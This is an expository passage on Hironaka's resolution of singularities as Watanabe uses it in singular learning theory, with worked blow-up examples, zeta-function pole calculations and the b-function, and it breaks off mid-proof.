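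The ratios are 1 for u and ½ for z, so λ is the smaller ratio, ½. The source text describes the substitution as replacing the origin, but because it leaves z alone, it blows up the whole z-axis. Blowing up only the origin would not have been enough, because in the chart x = uz, y = vz the function becomes z⁴(u² + v²), and the factor u² + v² still vanishes along the line u = v = 0.

A line of zeros can also appear partway through. Let K = x² + (y² + z²)², which belongs to a family that Kurumadani treats. After a blow-up of the origin, the chart x = ux̃, y = u, z = uz̃ gives

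K = u²(x̃² + u²(1 + z̃²)²), with Jacobian u².

The leftover factor is zero at x̃ = u = 0 for every z̃, so we blow up that line by writing x̃ = ux̂. Then K is u⁴ times a unit, the Jacobian is |u|³, and the ratio is (3 + 1)/4 = 1. The remaining charts give 1 or 3/2, so λ = 1, compared with 3/2 for a regular model with three parameters.

The centre of a blow-up can be the whole optimal set. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) uses this centre for models in which some parameters must be zero and the others are free. In the simplest case, K = x_1² + … + x_r². A single blow-up along the optimal set then gives 2k = 2 and h = r − 1, so λ = r/2, which matches the earlier formula for smooth optimal sets.

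The choice of centre matters. Hirose reports that an earlier rule for choosing it, which picks the variable with the smallest exponent in each term, runs forever on some polynomials.

The sum of squares also shows why λ is a *real* log canonical threshold. For x² + y² + z², blowing up the origin leaves a factor such as 1 + v² + w², which has complex zeros but no real ones. Over the complex numbers, those zeros contribute a ratio of 1, so the complex threshold is 1, while λ = 3/2. Benito, Faber and Smith (2013), in *Measuring Singularities with Frobenius*, an introduction to the complex theory, caution that the real case can differ because some of a polynomial's zeros may not be real. A value of λ copied from a table of complex thresholds may therefore be too small.

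### Errors in hand computation

Dropping the Jacobian makes the ratios too small. For x² + y² it gives ½ instead of 1, so a quick test is to check that the method gives d/2 on a regular model. Another test is to make an unnecessary blow-up. The crossed lines K = x²y² are already in normal crossing form, with λ = ½ and m = 2. Blowing up the origin anyway gives u⁴v² with Jacobian |u| in the first chart. Both ratios are ½, so nothing changes. Without the Jacobian, the ratio for u would be ¼, and further blow-ups at the crossing would give 1/6, 1/8 and so on toward zero. Benito and colleagues describe the Jacobian as a correction for the multiplicity that any blow-up adds, which makes different resolutions comparable.

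A subtler version of the mistake is to keep only the Jacobian of the latest blow-up. In the second blow-up of y² + x⁴, using |u_2| instead of u_2² gives 2/4 = ½ rather than 3/4.

Dropping a chart makes λ too large or leaves it unchanged, because the minimum then runs over fewer numbers. For y² + x⁴ the wrong answer was 1 = d/2, which is a suspicious value. K is never negative, so at an optimal parameter, in any direction where its second derivative vanishes, the third must vanish too, and K grows no faster than a fourth power. λ is therefore less than d/2 whenever the Hessian at such a parameter is degenerate and the prior is positive there.

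**Stopping before the leftover factor is a unit** also makes λ too large. For the cusp, stopping after one or two blow-ups gives ½ for K, the value it would have if the curve had no sharp point. This mistake usually comes from checking only the chart's origin. For example, K = (y − x)² + x⁴ is the earlier example in slanted coordinates, so λ = 3/4. The first chart gives u²((v − 1)² + u²). The leftover factor is 1 at u = v = 0, so the resolution looks finished there, but the factor is zero at u = 0, v = 1. You can find such points by setting the exceptional coordinate to zero in the leftover factor and solving for all the zeros of what remains.

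Hirose lists a rule that provides an independent check. If K is a sum of two functions with no parameters in common and the prior factors in the same way, their λ's add. The function y² has λ = ½ and x⁴ has λ = ¼, which confirms the 3/4.

The other check works for two parameters and needs only a sketch. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) builds an exact algorithm on it. We plot each term x^α y^β of K as the point (α, β), attach to each point the quadrant above and to the right of it, and take the convex hull. If the diagonal α = β enters the hull at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ, under a condition explained below. For (y² − x³)², the points (0, 4), (3, 2) and (6, 0) lie on one line, which meets the diagonal at δ = 12/5, so λ = 5/12. For y² + x⁴, the same method gives δ = 4/3 and λ = 3/4.

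For each edge of the region, setting x = 1 in the terms along that edge must leave a polynomial in y whose nonzero roots all have multiplicity at most δ. The cusp satisfies this condition because (y² − 1)² has double roots and 2 is less than 12/5. The function (y − x)² fails it because (y − 1)² has a double root and δ = 1. The sketch would give λ = 1 for this function, but the correct value is λ = ½, since the function is a square in the coordinate y − x.

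## Hironaka's theorem as Watanabe states and uses it

In every example so far, a few well-chosen blow-ups turned K into a product of powers times a unit in each chart. Hironaka's theorem guarantees the same outcome for every analytic K. To use it, readers of Watanabe need only the statement and a few short arguments that adapt it to statistics.

### The statement

Let K be analytic on an open set that contains the closed and bounded region W, and let it be zero somewhere on W but not everywhere. In the form that Watanabe gives in his 2022 survey, there exist a d-dimensional analytic manifold M and a proper analytic map w = g(u) from M to parameter space. The map is one-to-one away from the zeros of K. Every point of M that lies over a zero of K has local coordinates in which

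K(g(u)) = u_1^(2k_1) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u_1^(h_1) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|.

The exponents are non-negative integers, at least one k_j is positive, and b is a positive function. The part of the integral away from the zeros is negligible, so the theorem doesn't need to describe K there.

This form adds to what Hironaka proved. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026), an economics paper, quotes the underlying theorem from the grey book. For any non-constant analytic function f near a point where f is zero, the theorem gives f(g(u)) = ±u^κ and |g′(u)| = b(u)|u^h|. The sign can be negative, the exponents κ can be odd, and there is no prior.

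### What each clause provides

M and W both have dimension d, so g has a Jacobian determinant and the change-of-variables formula applies. Popular statements of the theorem often describe only the zero set. *The Hironaka theorem on resolution of singularities* (Hauser 2006), a guide to the proof, opens with the statement that a manifold can parametrise the solutions of any system of polynomial equations. For example, the cusp y² = x³ is the image of a line under t ↦ (t², t³). This version doesn't help with a Bayesian integral, because the curve has no area and its parametrisation doesn't describe K at nearby points off the curve. Watanabe needs embedded resolution, in which the new coordinates cover a whole neighbourhood of the zero set.

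Properness, which ensures that finitely many charts suffice, also prevents a resolution from omitting points where K is not yet in normal crossing form. For example, if we blow up the origin once for K = y² + x⁴ and delete the point u = v = 0, where the leftover factor v² + u² vanishes, what remains is still a manifold. Its map to the plane is still analytic, and one-to-one away from the zero of K. K is in normal crossing form at every remaining point, and all the ratios equal 1, which would give λ = 1, but the correct value is 3/4. Only properness fails, because the preimage of a closed disc around the origin is missing a point, so it is not compact and no finite number of closed boxes can cover it.

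The change-of-variables formula holds because the map is one-to-one away from the zeros of K, and both the zeros and their preimage have volume zero. If the map were two-to-one elsewhere, the integral would count some parameters twice.

The later proofs compute directly with the normal crossing form. They measure the set where u^(2k) < ε one coordinate at a time and use the analytic function u^k as a square root of K.

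The theorem has to state the form of the Jacobian separately. Away from the zeros of K, g has an analytic inverse, so g′(u) can vanish only where K(g(u)) does, which is on coordinate hyperplanes. But a function that vanishes only there need not be a product of powers of the coordinates times a unit. For example, u_1² + u_2² vanishes only where u_1 = u_2 = 0, which lies inside those hyperplanes. The Jacobian gets its form from the blow-ups, each of which contributes a power of its exceptional coordinate. In the algorithm of Bierstone and Milman (1999), in *Resolution of Singularities*, every new centre must have normal crossings with the exceptional sets of the earlier blow-ups, so the product of all the Jacobians remains a product of powers times a unit.

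Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, describes the same structure without starting from charts. The zeros of K(g(u)) form finitely many smooth hypersurfaces (of dimension d − 1) in M, which cross like coordinate hyperplanes where they meet. Each hypersurface has one pair (k, h), the same in every chart it passes through. For the cusp, 5/12 appeared in two charts because both contain part of the exceptional curve of the third blow-up. The multiplicity m is the largest number of hypersurfaces with ratio λ that share a point.

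### From Hironaka's statement to Watanabe's

Texts usually pass over the steps in between, but Jin writes them out in a supplement.

The even exponents and the positive sign come from K ≥ 0. Suppose K(g(u)) = η(u)u^κ near a point, where η is a unit. When all coordinates are small and positive, u^κ is positive, so η must be positive because K ≥ 0. If any κ_j were odd, changing the sign of u_j would make u^κ negative, and K would be negative too. Every exponent is therefore even, and we can write κ = 2k.

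This argument needs room on both sides of u_1 = 0, which an optimal parameter on the edge of W may not have. Let the model be a normal distribution with mean w between 0 and 1 and variance 1, and let the true mean be −1. The best parameter is w = 0, and

K(w) = ½(w + 1)² − ½ = w(1 + w/2).

The exponent of w is 1, so k = ½ and λ = 1. The classical value d/2 = ½ requires the optimum to lie in the interior of W. Jin allows for optima on the boundary by letting k take half-integer values.

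To remove the unit η, choose a coordinate with a positive exponent, say u_1, and replace it with

u_1′ = u_1 η(u)^(1/κ_1).

Raising u_1′ to the power κ_1 produces exactly the missing factor η. The root is analytic because η is positive. At u_1 = 0, the derivative of u_1′ with respect to u_1 is η^(1/κ_1), which is not zero, so u_1′ can serve as a coordinate together with the others. (Jin multiplies every coordinate by the same power of η, with the same result.)

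For K = x² + y², the first chart of the blow-up gave K = u²(1 + v²) with Jacobian |u|. The new coordinate is u′ = u√(1 + v²), which is the distance from the origin with a sign attached. Then K = u′², and the volume element |u| du dv becomes

|u′| du′ dv/(1 + v²).

This is r dr dθ written in terms of the slope v = tan θ instead of θ. The exponent h = 1 has not changed, and the unit b(v) = 1/(1 + v²) remains in the Jacobian. In general we cannot remove b as well, but on a closed chart it lies between two positive constants, so it changes the integral only by a bounded factor. Wang and Yang also leave a unit in front of K, and they read off the same exponents.

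A prior that vanishes somewhere requires more care, because resolving K alone may not turn φ into a product of powers. The condition that Jin adapts from the grey book is φ = φ_1φ_2, where φ_1 is positive and smooth and φ_2 is analytic and never negative. The remedy is to apply Hironaka's theorem to the product Kφ_2. (The map g is then one-to-one away from the zeros of the product, which still have volume zero.)

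This works because of a lemma. If a product of analytic functions equals u^c near the origin, each factor is a product of powers of the coordinates times a unit. If fF = u^c and c_1 > 0, then fF is zero on the hyperplane u_1 = 0. If neither factor were identically zero there, each would vanish only on a subset of volume zero in the hyperplane, and their product would be nonzero somewhere on it. So one factor vanishes on the whole hyperplane, and its power series is divisible by u_1. We can cancel u_1 from both sides and repeat the argument until no coordinates are left on the right. The remaining factors then multiply to 1, so they are units.

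The crossed lines K = x²y² show what the prior can do. K is already in normal crossing form, with λ = ½ and m = 2 under a uniform prior. Now let the prior on the square [−1, 1]² be (3/8)(x − y)², which vanishes along a diagonal through the crossing. The product K(x − y)² is zero on three lines through the origin, and one blow-up separates them. With x = u and y = uv,

K = u⁴v², (x − y)² = u²(1 − v)², and the Jacobian is |u|.

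The exponent h for u is 2 + 1 = 3, so its ratio is (3 + 1)/4 = 1, while the ratio for v is still ½. The other chart is symmetric. So λ = ½ but m = 1. The prior gives so little weight to the crossing that the log log n term disappears from the free energy.

Jin handles the boundary of W in the same way. If W is the set where some analytic functions q_i are all non-negative, Jin includes the q_i in the product. In the final charts, each q_i is then a product of powers of the coordinates times a unit. The coordinate hyperplanes cut a chart into 2^d smaller cubes, and each q_i keeps one sign on each cube. Apart from a set of volume zero, each small cube therefore lies either inside W or outside it, and only those inside count.

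The difference can be large at a sharp corner. Let W be the thin region 0 ≤ y ≤ x² with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and let K = x² + y². On the whole plane, λ = 1. After two blow-ups, (x, y) = (u_2, u_2²v_2), and W becomes the region 0 ≤ u_2 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ v_2 ≤ 1. On this region K is u_2² times a unit and the Jacobian is u_2², so λ = 3/2. The points with ratio 1 in the charts all lie outside this region. The value 3/2 agrees with the exponent in the area under the parabola from 0 to √ε, which is ε^(3/2)/3.

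### What the theorem leaves open

Every K has infinitely many resolution maps, because one can always blow up again, but Watanabe notes that λ and m are the same for all of them. The zeta function determines both numbers, and its definition does not involve g. The exponents are therefore only a means of calculating λ and m, as Wang and Yang stress.

The theorem also does not provide a practical method for finding the map. Watanabe's survey cites Hironaka's 1964 paper for an algebraic algorithm of repeated blow-ups, but Bierstone and Milman call Hironaka's result "highly non-constructive". Explicit algorithms came later, and they can be slow. Brais (2025), in *Streamlining Resolution of Singularities with Weighted Blow-Ups*, explains that one recent algorithm raises derivatives of the function to powers that involve factorials, so even mild singularities soon become infeasible to resolve as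 the dimension or degree grows. A short proof can therefore show that λ exists and is rational for a model whose λ nobody has calculated.

The theorem does not apply when K is not analytic, and flat functions such as exp(−1/x²) show that its conclusion can then be false. Multiplying an analytic function by a positive smooth factor does not cause a problem, as the mixture example showed. Larsson says that networks with non-analytic activations would need a separate theory. Wang and Yang treat rectifier networks, but they rely on an upper bound for λ that Nagayasu and Watanabe derived in 2023, which is half the number of parameters in the smallest network that represents the truth. Bounding the free energy from above does not require a full resolution, since it is enough to find one large enough set of nearly optimal parameters.

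### What a proof contains

A modern proof constructs an invariant, a measure of how bad the singularity is at each point, and shows that its largest value strictly decreases under a prescribed sequence of blow-ups. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) summarises the method this way. No sequence of possible values can decrease forever, so the process ends. Bierstone and Milman use a finite list of numbers, compared in dictionary order. The first entry is the order of the function, the lowest total degree in its Taylor series. The function y² + x⁴ has order 2, and after one blow-up the leftover factor v² + u² still has order 2, but the exponent 4 on x has been replaced by 2 on u. The later entries detect such progress through a related problem with one variable fewer each time, which is the induction on dimension.

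The invariant also has to depend on earlier blow-ups. Brais gives the example x² = y²z², a surface that is singular along both the y-axis and the z-axis. Swapping y and z leaves the equation unchanged, so a rule that respects this symmetry cannot single out one axis and must blow up the origin. Substituting x = uv, y = u, z = uw then gives v² = u²w², the same equation again. But one of the two singular lines now lies in the exceptional set, which distinguishes it from the other, so the rule can blow up that line next.

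Hauser presents part of the combinatorics as a two-player game that Hironaka devised. It is played on a set of exponent vectors, such as (4, 0) and (0, 2) for x⁴ and y². The first player names a set of coordinates, which amounts to choosing a centre. The second player picks one of them, which amounts to choosing a chart. In every vector, the entry at the picked coordinate is then replaced with the sum of that vector's entries in the named set. The first player wins when one vector is less than or equal to every other in each entry, so that its monomial divides all the others. For y² + x⁴, the first player names both coordinates each time and wins within two rounds. Hauser warns that finding a winning strategy is already a real challenge with three variables.

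A reader of Watanabe can skip all of this, because his arguments use only the map g and the two displayed equations. Even Alexander Grothendieck admitted, in a remark Hauser quotes, that he had not worked all the way through Hironaka's proof. Bierstone and Milman thought that only a handful of mathematicians had fully understood it, and did not include themselves.

### Versions from 1964 to 2026

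Hironaka's paper fills more than two hundred pages of the *Annals of Mathematics*. Its title mentions only algebraic varieties over a field of characteristic zero, a number system in which repeatedly adding 1 to itself never gives 0. Bierstone and Milman point out that the paper also covers real analytic spaces, which is the case Watanabe needs. In 1970 Michael Atiyah put the theorem into a local form suited to analysis and used it to divide distributions. Watanabe cites Atiyah and Masaki Kashiwara for earlier applications of the theorem. Larsson's global version follows from a 1997 theorem of Bierstone and Milman, the sentence after that theorem, and the argument from K ≥ 0.

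Most later work has improved the proof. According to Brais, Villamayor in 1989 and Bierstone and Milman in 1997 made the procedure canonical, meaning that it respects every symmetry of the singular space. *Strong resolution of singularities in characteristic zero* (Encinas and Hauser, 2002) gives a 25-page proof that builds on this work, and *Simple Hironaka Resolution in Characteristic Zero* (Włodarczyk, 2005) gives a 44-page proof. For a curious reader, either of these papers or Hauser's guide is a better place to start than the original.

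In 2019 two groups, Abramovich, Temkin and Włodarczyk, and McQuillan with a collaborator, found much faster algorithms that use weighted blow-ups, which give different coordinates different weights. For the cusp, the substitution x = s², y = s³t turns y² − x³ into s⁶(t² − 1) in a single step, with Jacobian 2s⁴. For K = (y² − x³)² the ratio for s is (4 + 1)/12 = 5/12, which took three ordinary blow-ups to find. But the points (s, t) and (−s, −t) go to the same (x, y), so the new space has a symmetry. Geometers handle this with stacks, spaces that record such symmetries, and the invariant then needs no record of earlier blow-ups. Brais extends a simpler graphical construction of the weights to every dimension, which removes the factorials. Ordinary blow-ups are enough for Watanabe's purposes, since his statement requires a manifold and a one-to-one map.

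In February 2026, Bérczi still described resolution of singularities as open in positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. In December, *Resolutions* (Bhatt and Kollár, 2026) released a proof from an anonymous sender. The proof is about 4.5 million lines of code in the proof checker Lean. Watanabe's theory does not depend on this proof because his parameters are real numbers.

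### The theorem as a black box

Researchers in other fields now use the theorem much as Watanabe does. Jin studies an agent whose data fit many explanations equally well. In one example,

K(q, c) = ½q²[(c − δ)² + (q − c)²]

with δ between 0 and 1, where q is a worker's ability and c her circumstances. K is zero on the line q = 0, where λ = ½, and at the isolated point (δ, δ), where λ = 1. The posterior therefore concentrates on the line, and she comes to blame her own ability. The proof sketch for the general result spends one sentence on resolution, citing Hironaka and the grey book, and then works only with u^(2k) and u^h.

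Larsson studies a simple model of noisy gradient descent, in which a strong force holds a randomly moving particle near the zeros of K. His results suggest that the particle drifts toward the more singular parts of the zero set. He states Hironaka's theorem and explains in a few lines where it comes from, but proves nothing about it. He also discloses that he used AI to learn unfamiliar material, particularly material related to algebraic geometry, which is encouraging for readers who come to the theorem from probability.

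Wang and Yang quote Hironaka's theorem in an appendix to their paper on prediction error, and their general bound then holds for whatever λ the model has. To calculate λ for matrix completion, which recovers a low-rank matrix from some of its entries, they had to construct the blow-ups explicitly. The answer has four cases, depending on the size of the matrix, its true rank and the rank that the model allows.

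## First use in the proofs: the volume of nearly optimal parameters

Watanabe first needs Hironaka's theorem to measure the set of nearly optimal parameters. Write

V(ε) = ∫ φ(w) dw over the set where K(w) < ε

for the prior probability that K is below ε. The penalty in the free energy is roughly −log V(1/n). With the resolution map, Watanabe shows that V(ε) behaves like a constant times ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1). In the grey book this is the work of chapter 4, *Zeta function and singular integral* (2009), which follows methods of Gel'fand and Atiyah.

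### The zeta function

Instead of V itself, the proof studies the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

which is the prior average of K^z, for complex z. If z has a positive real part, the integral converges because K is bounded on W. If z is negative, K^z is huge near the optimal parameters, and the integral converges only if there is little prior volume around them. The value of z at which it first diverges is therefore a measure of that volume.

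With one parameter u between 0 and 1, K = u^(2k) and a weight u^h, the integral is

∫ u^(2kz) u^h du = 1/(2kz + h + 1).

The integral converges only when the real part of z is greater than −(h + 1)/(2k), but the right-hand side is defined for every z except −(h + 1)/(2k), where it has a pole. Analytic continuation means using such a formula beyond the range where the integral converges. By a theorem of complex analysis, there is at most one way to do this. The order of a pole is the power of the vanishing factor in the denominator, here 1.

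### One chart at a time

For a general K, the part of W where K stays above some positive constant contributes no poles, because the integral over it converges for every z. Near the zeros of K, substitute w = g(u). Since g is proper, finitely many charts are enough, and ζ(z) is a sum of integrals

∫ u^(2kz) u^h b(u) du over the cube [0, 1]^d,

plus a function without poles. Each chart has its own k, h and b, and b now includes the chart's share of the partition of unity.

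If b is constant, the integral splits into a product of one-variable integrals:

b · 1/(2k_1z + h_1 + 1) ⋯ 1/(2k_dz + h_d + 1).

The poles are at −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j), for each j with k_j > 0. When several coordinates have the same ratio, their poles coincide and the orders add up. The integral splits into one-variable integrals because K is in normal crossing form. If K = x² + y², K is a sum rather than a product, and the integral of (x² + y²)^z doesn't separate into an x part and a y part.

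If b is not constant, we can expand it in a Taylor series, as *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) does. A term with an extra factor u_j^r has its pole further to the left, at −(h_j + r + 1)/(2k_j). By keeping more and more terms, we can continue ζ(z) to the whole complex plane, and all its poles are negative rational numbers.

The largest pole in any chart is −λ, and its order is at most m. The sum over charts has exactly this pole if the charts' leading terms do not cancel. In a chart where m coordinates attain λ, the integral grows like a coefficient times 1/(z + λ)^m as z approaches −λ. The coefficient is the product of 1/(2k_j) over those m coordinates, times an integral of b over the other coordinates with the m coordinates set to zero. It is finite because the other coordinates have larger ratios, and nonnegative because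 b is nonnegative. Contributions from different charts therefore cannot cancel at −λ, though they can at poles further left.

Watanabe's 2022 survey contains a slip at this step. He splits b into its value with the m coordinates set to zero and a remainder, and writes that the remainder's largest pole is smaller than −λ or has order "larger than m", which should be "smaller than m". The remainder vanishes when all m coordinates are zero, so each of its terms contains at least one of them as an extra factor. That factor moves the coordinate's pole to the left, so any pole left at −λ has order at most m − 1.

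When K = u_1²u_2² and b = 1 + u_1, the constant 1 gives 1/(2z + 1)² and the remainder u_1 gives 1/((2z + 2)(2z + 1)), whose pole at −½ has order 1. If that pole had order larger than m, the remainder would dominate the volume and the formula would be wrong.

### From the poles to the volume

Let v(t) be the derivative of V(t), which Watanabe calls the state density function. Grouping parameters by their value of K gives

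ζ(z) = ∫ t^z v(t) dt.

Analysts call this integral the Mellin transform of v. Lin points out that v is strictly speaking a Schwartz distribution, a generalised function, but on a first reading it is enough to think of it as the derivative of the volume. Substituting t = exp(−s) shows that

∫ t^z · t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) dt = (m − 1)!/(z + λ)^m,

where t runs from 0 to 1. So a density of this form produces a pole of order m at −λ. The proof needs the converse, that such a pole forces v(t) to be close to a constant times t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) for small t. This is a standard result on inverting the Mellin transform. It requires that ζ, once its leading poles are subtracted, goes to zero for large |z|, as Watanabe noted in his 1999 paper. There is no geometry in it, and a reader can simply quote it. Integrating v from 0 to ε then gives

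V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), with C > 0.

For a chart with constant b, we can check the result using basic probability, without any transform. Suppose each u_j is drawn independently from the density proportional to u_j^(h_j) on [0, 1]. If k_j > 0, then −log u_j^(2k_j) has an exponential distribution with rate (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). So −log K is a sum of independent exponential variables, and K < ε means that the sum exceeds T = log(1/ε). The variables with the smallest rate, λ, control the tail. If there are m of them, their sum has a gamma distribution with shape m, whose tail decays like T^(m−1) exp(−λT) = ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

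One substitution now gives the free energy formula, apart from the sampling noise. The integral of exp(−nK) over the prior is ∫ exp(−nt) v(t) dt, and setting t = s/n turns it into a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), up to smaller terms. Its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. Lin does this calculation for every pole and obtains a complete expansion in powers of n and log n. Replacing K with the sample average K_n still requires a second use of the resolution map.

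### The whole calculation for K = x²y²

With a uniform prior on the unit square, K = x²y² is already in normal crossing form with k = (1, 1) and h = (0, 0). Its zeta function is

ζ(z) = ∫ x^(2z) dx · ∫ y^(2z) dy = 1/(2z + 1)².

The only pole is at −½ and has order 2, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

The volume takes only elementary calculus. K < ε means xy < √ε. For x below √ε, every y in the square satisfies this, which contributes an area of √ε. For larger x, y must be below √ε/x, and integrating √ε/x from √ε to 1 gives √ε · ½ log(1/ε). Adding the two,

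V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

At ε = 10⁻⁴, this volume is about 0.056. For the regular function x² + y² on the same square, the set is a quarter disc with area πε/4, about 0.00008. The singular model has more than 700 times as much prior volume within the same distance of the optimum.

Differentiating V gives v(t) = ¼ t^(−1/2) log(1/t). The factor ¼ agrees with the constant 1/(2^m (m − 1)! k_1k_2) in Watanabe's general formula.

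Watanabe's survey describes λ as a generalised dimension of the zero set of K, since log V(ε)/log ε tends to λ. The logarithmic factor makes the convergence very slow here. The last column of the table gives the share of V(ε) that lies in the square where x and y are both below 0.1.

| ε | V(ε) | Leading term ½√ε log(1/ε) | log V(ε)/log ε | Share near the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.056 | 0.046 | 0.31 | 18% |
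| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00102 | 0.00092 | 0.37 | 55% |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.94 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.84 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.42 | 76% |

Estimating λ from the volume at a single small ε gives a badly wrong answer, even at ε = 10⁻¹⁶. The last column tends to 100% as ε → 0, however small the square around the crossing. Watanabe uses a finer version of the volume formula that describes this concentration. In each chart, the limiting weight lies where all m of the coordinates that attain λ are zero, which for x²y² is only the origin. He needs the location of the volume as well as its total because the random part of the likelihood varies from point to point.

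### Why λ does not depend on the resolution

Different blow-ups of the same K give different charts and exponents, but the chart integrals always add up to the same function ζ(z), up to a part without poles. Since the largest pole of ζ(z) and its order determine λ and m, every blow-up gives the same λ and m. Geometers call λ and m birational invariants, and Watanabe's proofs use the term only in this sense.

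The unnecessary blow-up of x²y² at the origin gives an exact check. On the half of the square where y ≤ x, the coordinates u = x and v = y/x run from 0 to 1, K = u⁴v² and the Jacobian is u, so this half contributes

∫ u^(4z+1) du · ∫ v^(2z) dv = 1/((4z + 2)(2z + 1)) = ½ · 1/(2z + 1)².

The other half contributes the same amount, and the total is 1/(2z + 1)², as before.

Some authors define λ through the zeta function from the start. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, states his theorem with −λ as the largest pole and m as its order, and mentions resolution only as a way to calculate them. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) uses the same definition.

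Only the smallest ratio is sure to be the same for every resolution. *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* (Grulha, 2026) explains, for complex functions, that an extra blow-up can add larger ratios to the list, some of which do not correspond to poles. The same happens over the reals. For K = x² + y², one blow-up gives the single ratio 1, and a second, unnecessary blow-up at a point of the exceptional curve adds 3/2. But with a uniform prior on the unit disc, polar coordinates give ζ(z) = 1/(z + 1), which has no pole at −3/2. Grulha also proves that the volume function determines all the actual poles and their orders.

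Changing the region W, by contrast, can change λ. Lin integrates powers of xy² over two triangles with a corner at the origin. On the triangle where y ≤ x, the threshold λ is 1/2, because the triangle has an edge on the x-axis, where y² vanishes. On the triangle where x ≤ y, which meets the x-axis only at the origin, λ is 2/3.

Conventions differ between papers, so copying values can cause mistakes. Lin puts −z in the exponent, so the poles are positive and the smallest is λ. For a list of functions f_1, …, f_r, both Lin and *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* raise the sum of squares to the power −z/2. If K is that sum, their threshold is 2λ, and a reader has to halve it to get λ.

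### What the b-function adds

Section 4.5 of the grey book introduces the b-function, also known as the Bernstein–Sato polynomial, which gives another way to continue ζ(z). For any analytic K there is, near each point, a differential operator D and a nonzero polynomial b(z) such that

D K^(z+1) = b(z) K^z.

The operator D may itself contain powers of z. The b-function is the polynomial of lowest degree for which such a D exists. For K = w², differentiating twice gives

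(d²/dw²) w^(2z+2) = (2z + 2)(2z + 1) w^(2z),

so D is one quarter of the second derivative and b(z) = (z + 1)(z + ½).

Watanabe used this identity in his 1999 paper. We replace K^z in the zeta function by D K^(z+1)/b(z) and integrate by parts so that the derivatives act on the prior. This gives 1/b(z) times an integral containing K^(z+1), which converges at least one unit further to the left. Repeating the step continues ζ(z) to the whole plane without any resolution. It also shows that every pole is a root of b or such a root shifted left by a whole number. Watanabe assumed that the prior is smooth and vanishes outside a bounded region, which removes the boundary terms. A uniform prior on a square does not satisfy this assumption, but the chart calculation still works for it.

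The roots of b are only candidates for poles of ζ(z). For K = w² and a smooth prior, −1 is a root but not a pole. Saito's *On real log canonical thresholds* (2007) proves that −λ is always a root and that m is at most its multiplicity. However, −λ need not be the largest root. For K = x² + y² + z², applying the Laplacian to powers of K gives the roots −1 and −3/2, and −λ is the smaller one, −3/2. This can happen even when λ is below 1. Saito adds a suitable sixth-degree polynomial to (x² + y² + z²)² and gets λ = 3/4, while the largest root is −2/3.

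Mikio Sato introduced b-functions for analytic functions and conjectured that they exist and have rational roots. Bernstein proved existence for polynomials, and Björk extended his method to analytic functions. In *B-Functions and Holonomic Systems* (1976), Kashiwara gave another proof of existence and showed that the roots are negative rational numbers. His proof of rationality uses Hironaka's theorem, so the b-function does not remove the need for it.

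Readers can skip the b-function on a first reading, because the chart integrals already give the continuation of ζ(z), its largest pole and the order of that pole, which are all the free energy formula requires from ζ(z). The b-function is more useful to someone with a polynomial K and a computer algebra system, since algorithms exist for computing b, and its roots give a short list of possible values of λ.

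## Second use in the proofs: dividing the log density ratio

The volume formula describes K, but the posterior depends on the sample average K_n, and nK_n differs from nK by the random term √(nK) ξ_n. If ξ_n stays bounded near the optimal parameters, it changes the free energy by only a bounded amount. But ξ_n contains the ratio f/√K, which is 0/0 at every optimal parameter. The proof resolves this by showing that u^k divides f in the new coordinates. Informal accounts tend to leave this step out. For example, *Illustrating Watanabe's Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model*, an online walk-through of the grey book, calculates λ from the zeta function and then states the free energy formula without addressing the randomness of the sample.

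### A regular model with the same problem

Take the regression y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise, where the noise is standard normal, x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the truth is a = b = 0. The model is regular. Comparing the two normal densities gives

f = −y(ax₁ + bx₂) + ½(ax₁ + bx₂)², and K = ½(a² + b²).

Now approach the origin along the ray (a, b) = (r cos θ, r sin θ). Since √K = r/√2,

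f/√K → −√2 y(x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ).

Like the ratio (aX + bY)/√(a² + b²), the limit has a fixed variance, here 2, but is a different random variable for each θ.

After the blow-up (a, b) = (u, uv),

f = u[−y(x₁ + vx₂) + ½u(x₁ + vx₂)²], and K = ½u²(1 + v²).

Both f and the square root of K now contain the factor u. If we take u√((1 + v²)/2) as the square root, the quotient is

√2[−y(x₁ + vx₂) + ½u(x₁ + vx₂)²]/√(1 + v²),

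which is analytic in u and v, even at u = 0. The exceptional curve has a separate point for each direction, so each limit has its own place.

This square root changes sign with u, while √K is never negative. The sign matters because opposite rays reach the same point of the exceptional curve from its two sides, and their limits of f/√K have opposite signs. Dividing by the signed root makes the limits agree. The crossed-lines regression y = abx + noise is singular, but unlike the regular model it needs no blow-up here, because K = a²b² is already in normal crossing form. Replacing √K with the signed root ab is enough, since f/(ab) = −xy + ½abx² is analytic.

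Classical statistics needs no blow-up in the regular case because f is linear in the parameters to first order. Watanabe (2007) points out in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* that, in suitable coordinates, K_n is approximately ½|w|² − ξ_n·w/√n, where ξ_n is a random vector with d entries. The direction of w enters through the dot product. In a singular model, a random function on the manifold must replace ξ_n.

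### Why u^k divides f

In each chart K(g(u)) = u^(2k). Since K is the mean of f, where positive and negative values can cancel, this alone does not limit the size of f. The limit comes from relatively finite variance, which in the chart means that, for some constant c,

E[f(X,g(u))²] ≤ c u^(2k).

Choose a coordinate with a positive exponent, say u_1, and expand f in powers of it:

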